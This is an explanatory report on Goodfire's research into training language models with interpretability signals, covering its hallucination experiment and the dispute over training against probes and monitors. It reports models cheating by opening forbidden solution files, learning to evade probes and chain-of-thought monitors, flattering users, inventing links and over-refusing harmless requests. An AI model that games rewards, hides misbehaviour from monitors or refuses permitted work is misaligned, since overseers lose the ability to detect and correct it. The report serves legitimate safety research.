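Every model trained with the "almost nested" strings, which were correct apart from an extra pair of closing brackets at the end, learned to count. That is a lot of control for such an indirect intervention. Wang and Murfet had chosen the "almost equal" strings to make counting more complex, but their measurements showed that the strings had mainly made nesting simpler. The models still moved in the intended direction, but not for the intended reason, and this would be much harder to notice in a large language model.

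Wang and Murfet also applied patterning to a language model with 3 million parameters, targeting the induction circuit, which helps a model continue phrases it has already seen in a text. Giving the relevant tokens a weight of zero almost entirely prevented the circuit from forming, while multiplying their weight by four made it form sooner.

### What the plan lacked

In all four methods, someone chooses the concept, tokens or property in advance. Intentional design would make that choice separately for each example, but McGrath acknowledges that much of what this requires is still missing.

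McGrath wants much better ways to interpret gradients, a subject that has received little attention. The attributions in the pirate example cover features one at a time, but many concepts can't be separated so easily. For instance, models tend to represent the days of the week as points on a shared shape. McGrath told The Cognitive Revolution that a developer who wants to change how a model handles days in general gains little by adjusting Monday and then waiting for Tuesday to appear in the training data. To design whole circuits rather than single features, researchers would first have to understand those circuits, which they are only beginning to do.

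The tools also become outdated, because a sparse autoencoder describes the model whose activations it was trained on, and training keeps changing that model. If a feature's direction turned by 45 degrees, the old direction would pick up only about 71% of the feature's strength, along with parts of any other features that now overlapped with it. Goodfire lists this drift as perhaps the hardest of the problems.

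Long reinforcement learning runs pose different problems. A model working as an agent writes long sequences of tokens, choosing each one partly at random, and a gradient can't pass through a random choice the way it passes through a layer. The number of possible sequences is also enormous, and each involves far more activations than anyone could inspect. McGrath writes that little work has been done on this, although the most capable models now get much of their training this way.

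The essay's largest gap is in its central example. It asserts that "there are algorithms" for learning the maths without the pirate speech, but it doesn't describe one or report a result. In the interview, McGrath admitted to being cagier than he found comfortable as a scientist, partly for commercial reasons. He also wanted to be able to turn back if the techniques proved dangerous, which would be difficult if Goodfire had already published everything except the last step. He said that nobody should yet use them to train a frontier model, because they might ruin interpretability as an independent check on the result. That objection was at the centre of the dispute that followed.

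### Choosing among the lessons in a real dataset

Goodfire promised demonstrations within weeks. Its experiment on hallucinations, which used probes to supply the reward for reinforcement learning, came out on 11 February, according to its list of publications. The study closest to the pirate example, on preference tuning, came out on 11 June.

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) worked mainly with Dolci, a public dataset of about 260,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They used DPO, a method that trains a model directly on such pairs without a separate model to score answers. DPO on Dolci improves a model's general abilities but also introduces some unwanted behaviors, which the team tried to prevent while keeping the improvements. They chose the concept to suppress before training began, so their method still didn't offer the example-by-example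 choice McGrath had described.

Their theory treats the reward as a sum of scores for separate concepts. For a model that starts with probability π₀(y) of giving an answer y, the ideal result of training is

log π(y) = log π₀(y) + (s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + …) / β + constant

where each s is the score for one concept, such as politeness or bold text, and β controls how closely the model has to stay to its starting point. To stop the model learning concept 2, a developer can subtract s₂ from the reward, which the team calls reward shaping. Alternatively, steering or an inoculation prompt can make answers with that concept more likely from the start, so that there is less left to learn. A developer can also filter the data.

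Reward shaping replaces the reward r with r − λs, where s is the score for a trait such as bold text and λ sets the strength of the penalty. For example, a plain answer might have a reward of 0.8, while an answer with a bold-text score of 2 has a reward of 1.0. Setting λ to 0.2 lowers the second answer's reward to 0.6, so the plain answer now has the higher reward.

As a first test, the researchers planted a habit by changing about 5% of the training data so that the answers mentioned goblins. The resulting model brought up goblins in about half of its answers to unrelated questions. Their interventions greatly reduced these mentions and also worked on planted traits such as formality and overconfidence, although deleting individual tokens worked less well on these more diffuse traits. The test was fairly easy because the researchers knew exactly what they had planted.

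Formatting was harder to control. DPO on Dolci makes a model use more bold text, dashes, emojis, tables and horizontal rules. Bhalla and colleagues tried to suppress one of these at a time and counted all five with a simple text search, so the result doesn't depend on anyone's judgement. Suppressing one usually suppressed the others too, so a developer who wanted to remove emojis would probably have lost tables as well. A linear probe for a single kind of formatting behaved more like a detector of formatting in general. Sparse autoencoder features were more selective but had a weaker effect on their target, perhaps because the autoencoder had split each kind of formatting into several features and the team used only some. The equation above assumes that the concepts are independent, which these clearly weren't.

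The team got better results on safety, where DPO had made the models more willing to comply with harmful requests. On four models with 7 to 70 billion weights, only reward shaping fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests but not of harmless ones, while keeping much of the improvement in general ability. Inoculation prompting gave no consistent benefit, so the researchers dropped it from this experiment.

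The researchers first applied steering while the model processed the preferred answers, hoping to strengthen refusal, but the refusal direction ended up with less influence on the trained model's behaviour than before. Steering on the rejected answers worked better. Some of those answers were refusals of harmful requests, and rejecting them taught the model not to refuse. In the March interview, Goodfire's Dan Balsam had given preventative steering as an example of a method that doesn't fight backprop. Bhalla and colleagues concluded that steering can also give a model "an incentive to fight the intervention", depending on where the developer applies it.

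Habits that appear only in certain contexts were the hardest to correct. After DPO, the model flattered users who asked pseudo-profound questions about physics, invented web links when people asked for help with sensitive topics, wrote a dubious genre of fan fiction, and became better at recognising which benchmark a question came from. The best intervention reduced all four on average, but only the drop in invented links was statistically significant. *Predictive Data Debugging*, Goodfire's summary of the study, says that the model still invented links more often than it had before DPO.

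Flattery about physics combines two concepts, and the dataset contained few examples of flattery about other subjects from which to isolate flattery itself. When the researchers increased λ to suppress flattery in general, it fell only to about its level before DPO, which was already high. Raising λ beyond that point reduced the model's general abilities without reducing the flattery any further. Making a model more playful was much easier, although the model still lost some general ability, roughly in proportion to λ.

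Bhalla and colleagues think that future methods will have to account for how concepts are related, so that a developer could penalise emojis, say, without penalising formatting as a whole. Goodfire said that finding stronger techniques for context-specific behaviour was one of the most urgent items on its roadmap, and suggested rewriting the problematic training examples in the meantime.

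## February 2026: the experiment on hallucinations

The hallucination study was the first result Goodfire published from its plan for intentional design. It starts from the problem that reinforcement learning has no fixed rule for scoring the facts in a biography. Someone has to look up the names and dates, and a training run needs millions of such checks.

Goodfire's *Features as Rewards* proposes taking the score from the model's own activations. Earlier research found that activations carry information about whether a claim is true, but models don't seem to use it properly when they write. Goodfire suggests several possible reasons. Models also write fiction, so a model may not be confident that a given task calls for facts. Post-training may have rewarded fluent, confident answers because checking them was too expensive. Or the part of the model that checks facts may have little influence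 on the model's output.

Goodfire calls its method reinforcement learning from feature rewards (RLFR) and tried it on Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model with 12 billion weights. The "features" in the name are properties that probes read from the model's activations, and the experiment used no sparse autoencoder.

### Teaching the probes to check facts

Goodfire first needed labelled examples for the probes. It took about 20,000 questions from LongFact++, a set that calls for long factual answers on subjects such as medicine, law and history. Goodfire added an instruction to include plenty of specific detail and had Gemma answer each question four times. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a more capable Google model, then listed the checkable claims in each answer and looked them up on the web. It checked each claim twice, and Goodfire kept a verdict only if both checks agreed.

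This produced about 5 million claims, or 65 per answer. Gemini found support for 65.5% of them and judged 22.9% unsupported, which Goodfire counts as hallucinations. The rest stayed undecided.

Goodfire then showed Gemma the 1.14 million unsupported claims and told it that a student had written each one and a grader had flagged it. Gemma could maintain the claim, correct it, or retract it without replacing it. It maintained 39%, tried to correct 48% and retracted 13%. Gemini graded the replies and found that only 15% of the attempted corrections fixed the error, while 69% of the retractions withdrew the right thing.

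Goodfire trained four probes on these labels. The first goes through an answer token by token and marks where each claim begins and ends. The second estimates how likely a claim is to be false. The third and fourth grade corrections and retractions, respectively. All four are more complex than a weighted sum with a threshold. The first is a small transformer, and the others use attention to combine activations from many tokens. On new answers from the untrained model, the second probe separated false claims from the rest with an AUROC of 0.94.

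### One false claim and its reward

In one answer, Gemma wrote that the European Commission had blocked Siemens from buying Alstom's railway signalling business in 2005. The Commission did block a merger of the two companies, but in 2019.

During training, the model writes an answer, and a frozen copy of the original Gemma processes it. The first two probes use the frozen copy's activations. If the second probe puts the chance that a claim is false at 0.7 or more, the model may be trained on that claim by writing 32 different replies. Each reply continues the answer, typically with words such as "actually, let me check that". The frozen copy also processes the replies, and the grading probes score them from its activations.

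Before those scores count, the frozen Gemma also acts as a judge of form. An unreadable reply gets −0.2. A reply gets 0 if it is too vague, if it mentions the student or the grader, or if it defends the claim. For the others,

reward for a correction = c

reward for a retraction = 0.65 × (t − λ)

where c and t are the scores from the two grading probes and λ is a penalty on retractions. (Goodfire keeps c and t − λ between 0.1 and 0.95, and gives a correction at most 0.65 if it isn't specific enough.)

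The penalty is there because admitting ignorance is easier than knowing the right answer. Goodfire wanted 40% of the replies to be retractions, so λ starts at 0 and changes after every step:

new λ = λ + 0.2 × (share of retractions − 0.4)

If 90% of the replies are retractions, for instance, λ goes up by 0.1.

Suppose λ is 0.1 and the model writes only four replies to the Siemens claim. The first gives the year as 2019, and the probe scores it 0.8, which is also its reward. The second retracts the claim and scores 0.9, for a reward of 0.65 × 0.8 = 0.52. The third replaces 2005 with another wrong year and gets a reward of 0.2, and the fourth repeats 2005 and gets 0. The average reward is 0.38, so training makes the first two replies more likely and the last two less likely.

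The results at different stages of training show why the penalty was necessary. Of the false claims the probes caught, the untrained model fixed 4% and correctly retracted 13%. After 60 steps, it retracted 50% but fixed less than 3%. By the end of training at step 360, it fixed 17% and retracted 36%.

Each step needed rewards for 32,768 replies. Computing them for the first 300 steps cost $3,818. Goodfire estimates that Gemini with web search would have cost at least

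32,768 × 300 × $0.035 = $344,064

which is 90 times as much. The comparison leaves out the labels. At the same price of 3.5 cents per request, checking 5 million claims twice in batches of ten comes to about $35,000, and grading some 660,000 replies to about $23,000. Even with those included, the probes would cost less than a fifth as much as Gemini, and Goodfire can reuse them in later runs. The estimate also assumes that training with Gemini would need just as many replies, although a more accurate grader might need fewer. Goodfire puts the cost of the whole training run at about $2,500. That is less than the $3,818 for the rewards alone, so the two figures can't have the same basis.

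### What the 58% reduction consists of

For the test, Goodfire used 999 questions held out of training. The probes ran while the model was writing. Whenever they flagged a claim, the model wrote 32 candidate replies. The selection was narrowed to replies that took the most common action among the candidates, and a probe picked the best of these. Goodfire inserted this reply directly after the claim, and the model continued from there.

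The Siemens claim comes from this test. The model retracted it, saying that it was not aware of a blocked acquisition in 2005 and that the reader should check the source. Gemini accepted this as a correct retraction, although the retraction didn't mention that the Commission had blocked the merger in 2019.

The 58% reduction is a drop from an average of 17.5 hallucinations per answer in the untrained model to 7.4. The trained model averaged 15.8 without help from the probes, a reduction of 10%. Inserting the replies into the text lowered the average to 9.6, another 35 percentage points, because the model made fewer false claims after a correction or retraction. The replies also repaired a net 2.2 of the remaining false claims, which accounts for the last 13 points.

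The number of repairs is a net figure because some replies introduced errors. Of the 9.6 false claims in an average answer, the probes caught 5.4, a recall of 0.56. The model fixed 22% of those and correctly retracted 36%, about 3.1 in total. The probes' precision was 0.85, so 15% of the claims they flagged, or about 0.9 per answer, were not false. The untrained model had stood by roughly a third of such claims. The trained model challenged all of them, which is understandable because training never rewarded it for standing by a claim. Goodfire counts each of these as a new hallucination, which reduces the 3.1 repairs per answer to a net 2.2.

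The table gives averages over three runs.

| Set-up | False claims in the text | Left after repairs | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model alone | 17.5 | 17.5 | none |
| Trained model alone | 15.8 | 15.8 | 10% |
| Untrained model, probes and inserted replies | 13.0 | 12.0 | 31% |
| Trained model, probes, replies kept out of the text | 15.8 | 12.0 | 31% |
| Trained model, probes and inserted replies | 9.7 | 7.6 | 57% |
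| The same, with the best of 32 replies | 9.6 | 7.4 | 58% |

In its funding announcement, Goodfire said it had "reduced hallucinations in an LLM by half using interpretability-informed training". A model and its probes, working together, did achieve that. The training did not achieve it alone. Anyone who used the trained model without the probes would see a reduction of 10%, while the untrained model with the probes reached 31%, slightly more than half of the total improvement. Comparing the two monitored models at one reply per claim, training lowered the number of remaining errors from 12.0 to 7.6, or by 37%. That is a substantial effect, but it isn't half. (Choosing the best of 32 replies added only about 1.5 points, at a considerable cost in computing.)

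The 10% was a by-product of training. The model became somewhat more accurate in its ordinary writing, even though training rewarded only the replies, which averaged around 180 tokens, and never the accuracy of the answer they interrupted.

Goodfire also tried simpler alternatives. In one, it used supervised fine-tuning on the data that had trained the grading probes, then applied the same monitoring. In a single run, this reduced hallucinations by 39% but did not improve the model's unaided answers. The added complexity of reinforcement learning therefore seems to have been justified.

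Goodfire also tried having Gemma rate its own replies from 1 to 10. With 256 replies per claim from the untrained model, choosing by these ratings correctly handled 22% of the false claims the probes had caught, compared with 34% when choosing by the probes' scores and 17% with a single reply. Goodfire takes this as evidence that ranking replies by Gemma's activations works better than ranking them by its written ratings. But the grading probes were trained on more than 600,000 graded replies, while Gemma had only an instruction, so part of the gap may come from the labels. Comparing the probes with a classifier trained on the same labels but given only the text would show how much the activations add.

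### Weak points in the evaluation

Gemini produced the labels for the probes and judged the final answers, using the same instructions and search tool for both. If Gemini tends to mark obscure but true claims as unsupported, the probes learn to flag them, the model learns to withdraw them, and Gemini then counts the withdrawals as successes. Goodfire's researchers checked more than 500 random examples by hand, repeating the web searches. That should catch frequent errors, but a different grader for the final test would have been a stronger safeguard.

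A model can also reduce its hallucinations by making fewer claims. Without the inserted replies, the trained model made 63.4 claims per answer, almost the same as the 63.6 before training. With them, the number fell 7% to 59.1, but this explains little of the drop in hallucinations. The share of claims that were false fell by 41%, from about 27.6% to 16.2%, while the number of hallucinations fell by 45%.

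The choice of questions probably matters more. The test covered biography, medicine, law and citations, and the added instruction pushed the model to give specific details. More than a quarter of the untrained model's claims were false. The same system could do harm where errors are much rarer. If an answer contained 1.75 false claims instead of 17.5, the probes would catch about one of them, and the model would handle it correctly a little more than half the time. If the probes still raised about one false alarm per answer, the replies would introduce more errors than they removed.

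To look for side effects, Goodfire compared the model before and after training on ten standard benchmarks and found similar scores. Some of these comparisons are weak, because Goodfire's measurements of the untrained model were far below Google's published ones:

| Benchmark | Published, untrained | Measured, untrained | Measured, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 83.8 | 23.3 | 23.0 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 85.7 | 55.4 | 55.2 |
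| GSM8K (school maths) | 94.4 | 72.3 | 73.0 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 71.9 | 69.2 | 67.2 |

Goodfire says that differences in prompting, answer extraction and scoring may explain the gaps. The MATH test scored the untrained model far below its actual ability, so it might miss a real decline after training. On MMLU, where the measured baseline is close to the published one, the trained model lost two points. MMLU has around 14,000 questions, so a drop of that size on the full test would be unlikely to be due to chance. The drop is small, but MMLU tests factual knowledge, which the training was meant to improve.

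Goodfire also asked Gemini which answers it preferred overall, and Gemini chose the trained model's in 50.9% of cases. This comparison used answers without the inserted replies, so it doesn't show how much people would like the version that achieved the 58%, in which the model interrupts itself about six times per answer. Goodfire has put a selection of answers online, with the flagged claims and replies highlighted.

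The interruptions went badly wrong in about 3% of answers. In an answer about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real Supreme Court case, the model corrected a detail near the start but later said it knew of no such case. It then kept discussing the case and retracting what it had said. Goodfire expects a more capable model, trained with the replies already in the text, to stop doing this.

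### Whether the probes survived the training

A model trained against a probe may learn to change the activations the probe reads without changing its own behaviour. The probe would then be useless for monitoring the model.

The frozen copy was Goodfire's main protection against this. The probes read the frozen copy's activations, so changing the trained model's activations couldn't raise the reward, and no gradient passed through the probes. The model could still have found odd wording that misled the frozen copy. Goodfire included the checks on form and a penalty for drifting too far from earlier versions of the model partly to prevent that.

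After training, Goodfire tested the grading probes on the trained model's own activations. It used them to choose the best of 32 replies, once with the trained model's activations and once with the frozen copy's. With either set, the model fixed or correctly retracted about 55% of the false claims the probes had caught. Goodfire calls this "only a first data point" but an encouraging one.

The test wasn't very sensitive, though. A single reply from the trained model succeeded 52% of the time, and choosing among 32 replies raised that by only about three points, so even a badly damaged probe might have scored nearly as well. The detection probes provide a clearer comparison, since they caught 62% of the untrained model's hallucinations and 61% of the trained model's. But the model earned no reward for avoiding detection, so training was less likely to degrade those probes.

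Goodfire also concludes that changing behaviour was "far easier than changing representations". The experiment can't establish that, because the frozen copy prevented changes to the model's representations from earning reward. Comparing the two would require a run in which both could earn reward.

### Later tests on cheating and harmful answers

Goodfire made such a comparison later in the year. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) applied internal rewards to two other kinds of behaviour and varied whether the gradient could pass through the score.

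The first was cheating. The model Qwen3.5-9B had to combine given numbers to reach a target. Its instructions gave a range containing the target, and the exact number was in a file it was not allowed to open. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the share of attempts in which it opened the file rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. The researchers then subtracted a score from the reward, based on how far the model's activations pointed in a direction associated with cheating. The model almost stopped opening the file, and by the end it solved 96% to 98% of the problems without doing so. The target was always the lowest number in the range, so the model could have solved many of these problems by noticing that pattern. Discarding the attempts in which the model had cheated, instead of changing the reward, worked in only one of three runs.

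The habit carried over to chess puzzles, which had not been part of the training and came with a solution file the models were forbidden to open. The original model opened the file in 30% of attempts, the model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning in 99%, and the models trained with an internal score in at most 0.4%.

Before training, a probe for the forbidden action had an accuracy of 0.98, where 0.5 is chance. When the gradient could pass through the score, the same probe's accuracy fell to 0.57 after 150 updates, even though the cheating had stopped. When the score entered only as a reward, accuracy fell much less, to between 0.87 and 0.90, but the probe still made about five times as many errors as before training. A new probe fitted to the trained model reached 0.97 to 0.98 under every method, so the information was still in the model.

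The second test is closer to the hallucination study because the internal score supplied the entire reward. Fel and colleagues trained two models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and a version of Llama 3 8B with its refusals removed, to avoid harmful answers. Harmfulness on a set of dangerous requests fell from about 0.70 to 0.01 on both models when the scores came from a frozen copy. A rival method that passed the gradient through the probe reached 0.16 and 0.19. The original probe's AUROC dropped only from 0.87 to about 0.84 with the frozen copy, but it fell to between 0.58 and 0.64 within 50 updates when the gradient passed through the probe.

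The frozen copy didn't protect the quality of the answers. The models trained this way refused 14% to 20% of harmless requests, up from 2%. With longer training, their answers turned into moralising passages or repeated refusals, which still scored as harmless. The hallucination study stopped after 360 steps, so it doesn't show whether its model's replies would have deteriorated similarly. Fel and colleagues ran each setting in the harmfulness experiment only once, and they say it is an open question whether their monitoring results hold for frontier models.

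No outside group appears to have repeated the hallucination experiment by December 2026, although several have tested related ideas. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports that after training against probes for harmfulness and dishonesty, newly fitted probes could still detect both almost as well as before. This agrees with what Fel and colleagues found for new probes, but it doesn't mean the old ones keep working. *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026) also used a frozen scorer to reduce hallucinations, in a system whose agents look up documents before answering. Its scorer uses the strength of the signals from attention heads, the separate units within an attention layer, and the paper reports that this worked as a reward.

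*When Internal Feedback Goodharts*, a study of robots, had less success. It used sparse autoencoder features from the robot control model Octo-Base to choose between possible actions. The chosen actions scored much higher on the features than random ones did, but the robot did not complete its tasks more often. The features had been only loosely associated with success in a small pilot, whereas Goodfire's grading probes were trained directly on hundreds of thousands of replies that Gemini had marked as good or bad.

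## February 2026: the dispute over training on interpretability

The argument over Goodfire's plan began before the hallucination study came out. On 6 February 2026, the day after the funding announcement, Satya Benson (2026), in *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, asked LessWrong readers whether the company was properly managing the risks of its approach. Benson worried that an interpretability technique eventually stops working if training rewards a model for doing well on it. AI safety researchers knew this objection well and already called such training "the most forbidden technique".

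### Why a test has to stay out of training

A model that behaves well in every test may have the goals its developers intended, or it may have learned what the tests reward. Both kinds of model would give the same answers, so developers can't tell them apart by their answers alone. Interpretability might distinguish them by showing how the model arrived at its answers, but only if training has not rewarded the model for making its internal workings look good.

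If a probe detects cheating and training lowers the reward whenever the probe fires, the model can avoid the penalty by not cheating or by cheating in ways the probe misses. It earns the same reward either way. For example, a model might cheat in 500 of 1,000 attempts at a task, and the probe might catch 490 of those and raise no false alarms. Training then rewards the 500 honest attempts and the 10 undetected cheats. If training continues until the model makes only these two kinds of attempt, in the same proportions, the model will cheat about 2% of the time instead of 50%. But the probe, which used to catch 98% of the cheating, will now catch none of it.

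Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, described both effects in 2022. He wrote that such training partly produces better thoughts and partly bad thoughts that are harder to detect, so "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability" (quoted in Byrnes, 2026, *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*). In March 2025, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, turned the warning into a rule that developers should train only on a model's final output, never on the process behind it or the tools they use to study that process. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, credit Mowshowitz with the name.

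Some early evidence came from chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) describes an OpenAI experiment in which a monitor checked a model's chain of thought for signs of cheating on coding tasks, and training penalised the model for any it found. The model learned to cheat without making it obvious in its reasoning. In January 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommended that developers avoid training chains of thought to "look nice", all else being equal.

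How bad the trade is depends on what the developer would otherwise do with the tools. A commenter on williawa's *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* (2026) compared it with a company that keeps them for testing. This company trains a model, discards it if the tools catch it being misaligned, and tries again until one passes. Let c be the chance that a new model is misaligned in a way the tools can catch, and u the chance that it is misaligned in a way they can't. The model that finally passes is misaligned with probability

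u / (1 − c)

If c is 30% and u is 10%, that comes to 10/70, or about 14%.

Now suppose the company trains on the tools instead, and that this hides the problem in a fraction f of the catchable models and fixes the rest. The chance of ending up with a misaligned model is then

u + f × c

The two policies are equally risky when f is also 10/70. In this example, training on interpretability is the worse choice if it hides misalignment in more than about one in seven of the models that would otherwise be caught.

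williawa, who writes under that name on LessWrong, replied that a real model is not simply aligned or misaligned, since the same model may cheat on some tasks and not on others. The calculation also assumes that a company would throw away one expensive model after another, and that the next attempt would not have the same fault as the last. Still, it shows why improved behaviour alone can't settle the dispute. A developer would also need to know f.

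### Goodfire's replies

Goodfire had anticipated the objection. In the essay that introduced intentional design, McGrath compares it to genetic engineering. McGrath expects some fears about intentional design to prove false when investigated and others to be about things nobody should do.

The plan differs in one respect from the practice Mowshowitz warned about, which is to penalise the model whenever a detector fires. Goodfire would instead split the gradient into parts that correspond to concepts and choose which of them to apply. Benson pointed this out in the LessWrong thread but was unsure whether it mattered. A commenter called JBlack thought the approach would help only if the developers could correctly interpret every part. JBlack argued that they can't, so the pressure moves to the parts nobody understands.

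That condition is probably too strict. Nanda's reasoning about CAFT implies that when the data allow an acceptable solution, the developer only has to make the bad one harder to learn, which doesn't require understanding everything. But deleting the pirate direction failed, which gives JBlack some support, as do Bhalla and colleagues' later results with steering.

McGrath concedes that the simplest way of training with probes fails, because a model trained directly against a probe learns to evade it. He says that fairly simple changes, such as the frozen copy in the hallucination experiment, have worked much better. He also says Goodfire has found ways of modifying the gradient that training has not got around "in our experiments so far", but he doesn't describe those experiments.

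McGrath suggests training with one set of tools and testing with another, so that the tests remain an independent check. Training tools have to use little compute because they run all the time, whereas a developer can use far more on a thorough test before release. Developers might therefore use sparse autoencoders and parameter decomposition in training. The tools he would reserve for testing are activation oracles, models that answer questions in ordinary language about another model's activations, and AI agents that can investigate a model at length.

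How much such a split helps depends on whether the tools miss the same cheats. In the example above, 10 undetected cheats remained after training. A second tool that catches 90% of cheating, independently of the first, would find nine of them, while one that misses the same cheats as the first would find none.

McGrath recognises this problem. The most successful tools so far, sparse autoencoders and their relatives, share an assumption about how models represent things, so they might all miss something a model computed in another form. If every tool has to rely on a common principle, such as superposition, the tools can differ only so much. He is more hopeful about activation oracles because they can express more complicated relationships. But he calls all these solutions hypothetical and writes that developers would have to test them extensively before using them in a frontier training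 run.

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who also answered Benson's question, had no opinion on Goodfire but thought the general idea worth studying. He agreed with Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz about language models, unless interpretability becomes good enough to detect every bad thought. He offered the human brain as a counterexample. People feel bad when they merely believe that a distant friend is suffering, so something in the brain must read that belief and turn it into a reward.

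Byrnes thinks this works because the brain stores beliefs and desires separately and updates them in different ways. The reward changes what a person wants, but doesn't directly change the beliefs that produced the reward. A week later he added a correction, saying that if such a system deceived someone without setting off the alarm, the reward would still reinforce the deception. Language models don't have this separation between beliefs and desires. A commenter suggested creating it with gradient routing, by applying these rewards only to the weights responsible for desires, but nobody knows whether a language model has such weights.

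Goodfire's frozen copy provides a little of the same protection. williawa considers it safer than using a probe on the model in training, but less safe than the design Byrnes describes.

### Nanda's defence of the research

In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Neel Nanda defended research on such training, but not its immediate use in frontier models. He found the outcry odd because he and other safety researchers had been working on it for some time. He argued that developers will have to train models to behave well in strange situations where it is hard to say exactly what good behaviour looks like. Some of what matters to them may be easier to specify using the model's internals, such as whether it behaved well only because it knew someone was watching.

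Nanda also thinks critics hold training on a model's internals to a standard they don't apply to other training. All training optimizes some stand-in for what the developer wants. By convention, training on behaviour is considered fine and training on chains of thought is considered bad, but he sees no fundamental reason to allow training on behaviour and forbid it on internals. He thinks whether training on internals is acceptable depends on facts that researchers haven't yet established.

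One commenter did see a reason, arguing that a developer who trains on behaviour can still check the chain of thought and then the activations. If a developer trains on the activations and the bad behaviour disappears, there is nothing deeper to check. Others accept Nanda's demand for consistency but draw the opposite conclusion. According to *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, the safety researcher John Wentworth objects even to training on people's ratings of answers, because that also rewards bad behaviour that looks good.

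Nanda replied to the commenter that "internals" covers many things. If linear probes stop working, more complex probes may still work, and if all probes fail, activation oracles may still work. He also doubts that interpretability provides much of a check to lose yet. He trusts no existing lie detector, and he considers Anthropic's use of interpretability in its reports on new models experimental. That may be a little too pessimistic, since his own team's main example in December was Anthropic's test of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which altering the model's activations revealed misbehaviour that the ordinary tests had missed.

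He does think some versions are more dangerous than others. If the gradient passes through a probe, it shows precisely how to lower the probe's score, which may be much easier than changing the behaviour. If the probe supplies only a reward, training can only favour some of the attempts the model already makes. williawa argues that this is safer as long as the probe is accurate at the start, because nearly all the attempts that pass it will then be honest, like the 500 out of 510 above. A commenter on Nanda's post guessed the reverse, that a model which learns to avoid one probe through rewards will avoid other probes too.

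A commenter also pointed out that labs have long used reward models, which are essentially language models with a linear probe on the last layer, without obvious harm to interpretability. But a reward model is normally separate from the model being trained, so this precedent is closer to Goodfire's use of a frozen copy than to putting a probe on the model being trained.

Nanda worries more about developers who keep refitting the probe, say every 100 steps. Someone can probably fit a new probe after training against a fixed one, but repeated refitting may eventually leave the property unreadable by any probe. Unfortunately, he wrote, refitting would probably also make the method more effective.

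The purpose of the training also matters. Nanda sees little danger in using a model's internals to make it write tidier code or adapt to a user's language and culture. He worries more about training against cheating, because it might damage the ability to detect deception in general. By that standard, pirate speech is a fairly safe target. Hallucinations are harder to classify, because a probe for false claims may rely on some of the same information as a lie detector.

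### Whether training removes behaviour or hides it

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 partly answer several of these questions. Fel and colleagues' later tests at Goodfire mostly support williawa on gradients and rewards, since the original probe lost much less accuracy when it supplied only a reward. However, Wehner and Fritz cite research by Gupta and Jenner in which models learned to evade ordinary linear probes even with reinforcement learning, though they did not learn to evade probes with more robust designs.

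*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, a September 2026 study from ETH Zurich and Tübingen, tested the refitting that worried Nanda. The researchers trained models with 7 to 14 billion weights against probes for harmfulness and dishonesty, and let the gradient pass through the probes. In the study, a "frozen" probe keeps its own weights fixed while it reads the changing model. Goodfire also froze the model that the probe reads, so the study's poor results with frozen probes don't contradict Goodfire's.

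With fixed probes, training reduced the probes' penalty to zero, but the models still gave harmful answers. But when the researchers updated the probes after every training step, harmfulness fell sharply. One model's honesty score on questions that pressured it to lie rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe, with little effect on its general abilities.

Nanda was therefore right that refitting would make the method more effective, but newly fitted probes still worked. Their AUROC was 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 for the two original models, and 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty, compared with 0.99.

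Those figures come from running a fixed collection of labelled answers through each model. They show that the model still distinguishes harmful from harmless text it is given, but they are weaker evidence that a probe would catch the model's own harmful plans. The researchers also limited how far training could change the models, and they leave open whether the result would hold under stronger training.

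Another problem was that the training against harmfulness removed harmful answers without teaching the models what to do instead. At most 1% of the selected models' responses to harmful requests were explicit refusals, and a large share were garbled text. One model, asked how to make a bomb, explained how to cook a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas. The honesty training didn't have this problem and produced coherent answers that challenged false claims.

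The Zurich and Tübingen team cites two earlier studies, by Cundy and Gleave and by Taufeeque and colleagues, in which training against a detector could lead to either better behaviour or evasion. The outcome depended on the quality of the detector, the training method and how strongly the developer limited the model's drift.

A small experiment by Wehner and Fritz raises doubts about the rule that developers should train only on outputs. They used preference tuning to make Gemma 3 1B, a Google model with a billion weights, less toxic. The model generated five answers to each prompt, and the least toxic became the preferred answer and the most toxic the rejected one. They ranked the answers with either an ordinary text classifier or one or more probes on the model's activations, with no gradient passing through the probes. Before training, 23% of the model's answers were toxic.

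| Judge | Toxic answers after training | AUROC of probes kept out of training | AUROC of newly fitted probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Training with the text classifier reduced toxicity most, but it also did the most damage to the probes, even though that training used no probe. Wehner and Fritz suggest that when a model has to tell answers apart by what a probe reads, training favors keeping that information clear. They describe their results as noisy. They ran each version only once and measured toxicity on 100 prompts, so the difference between 11% and 15% is four answers.

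They also tried passing the gradient through the probe while fine-tuning the model on toxic comments. This only reduced the share of toxic answers from 38% to 35%. The probes used in training became slightly less accurate, but new probes worked about as well as new probes did after ordinary fine-tuning.

*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reports a similar problem with written reasoning. Training a model against a monitor that sees only its outputs, not its chain of thought, can still lead to reasoning that hides bad behaviour. Keeping a tool out of training therefore doesn't guarantee it will still work afterwards. This weakens the case for treating outputs as safe to train on and internals as forbidden, but it doesn't make training on internals any safer.

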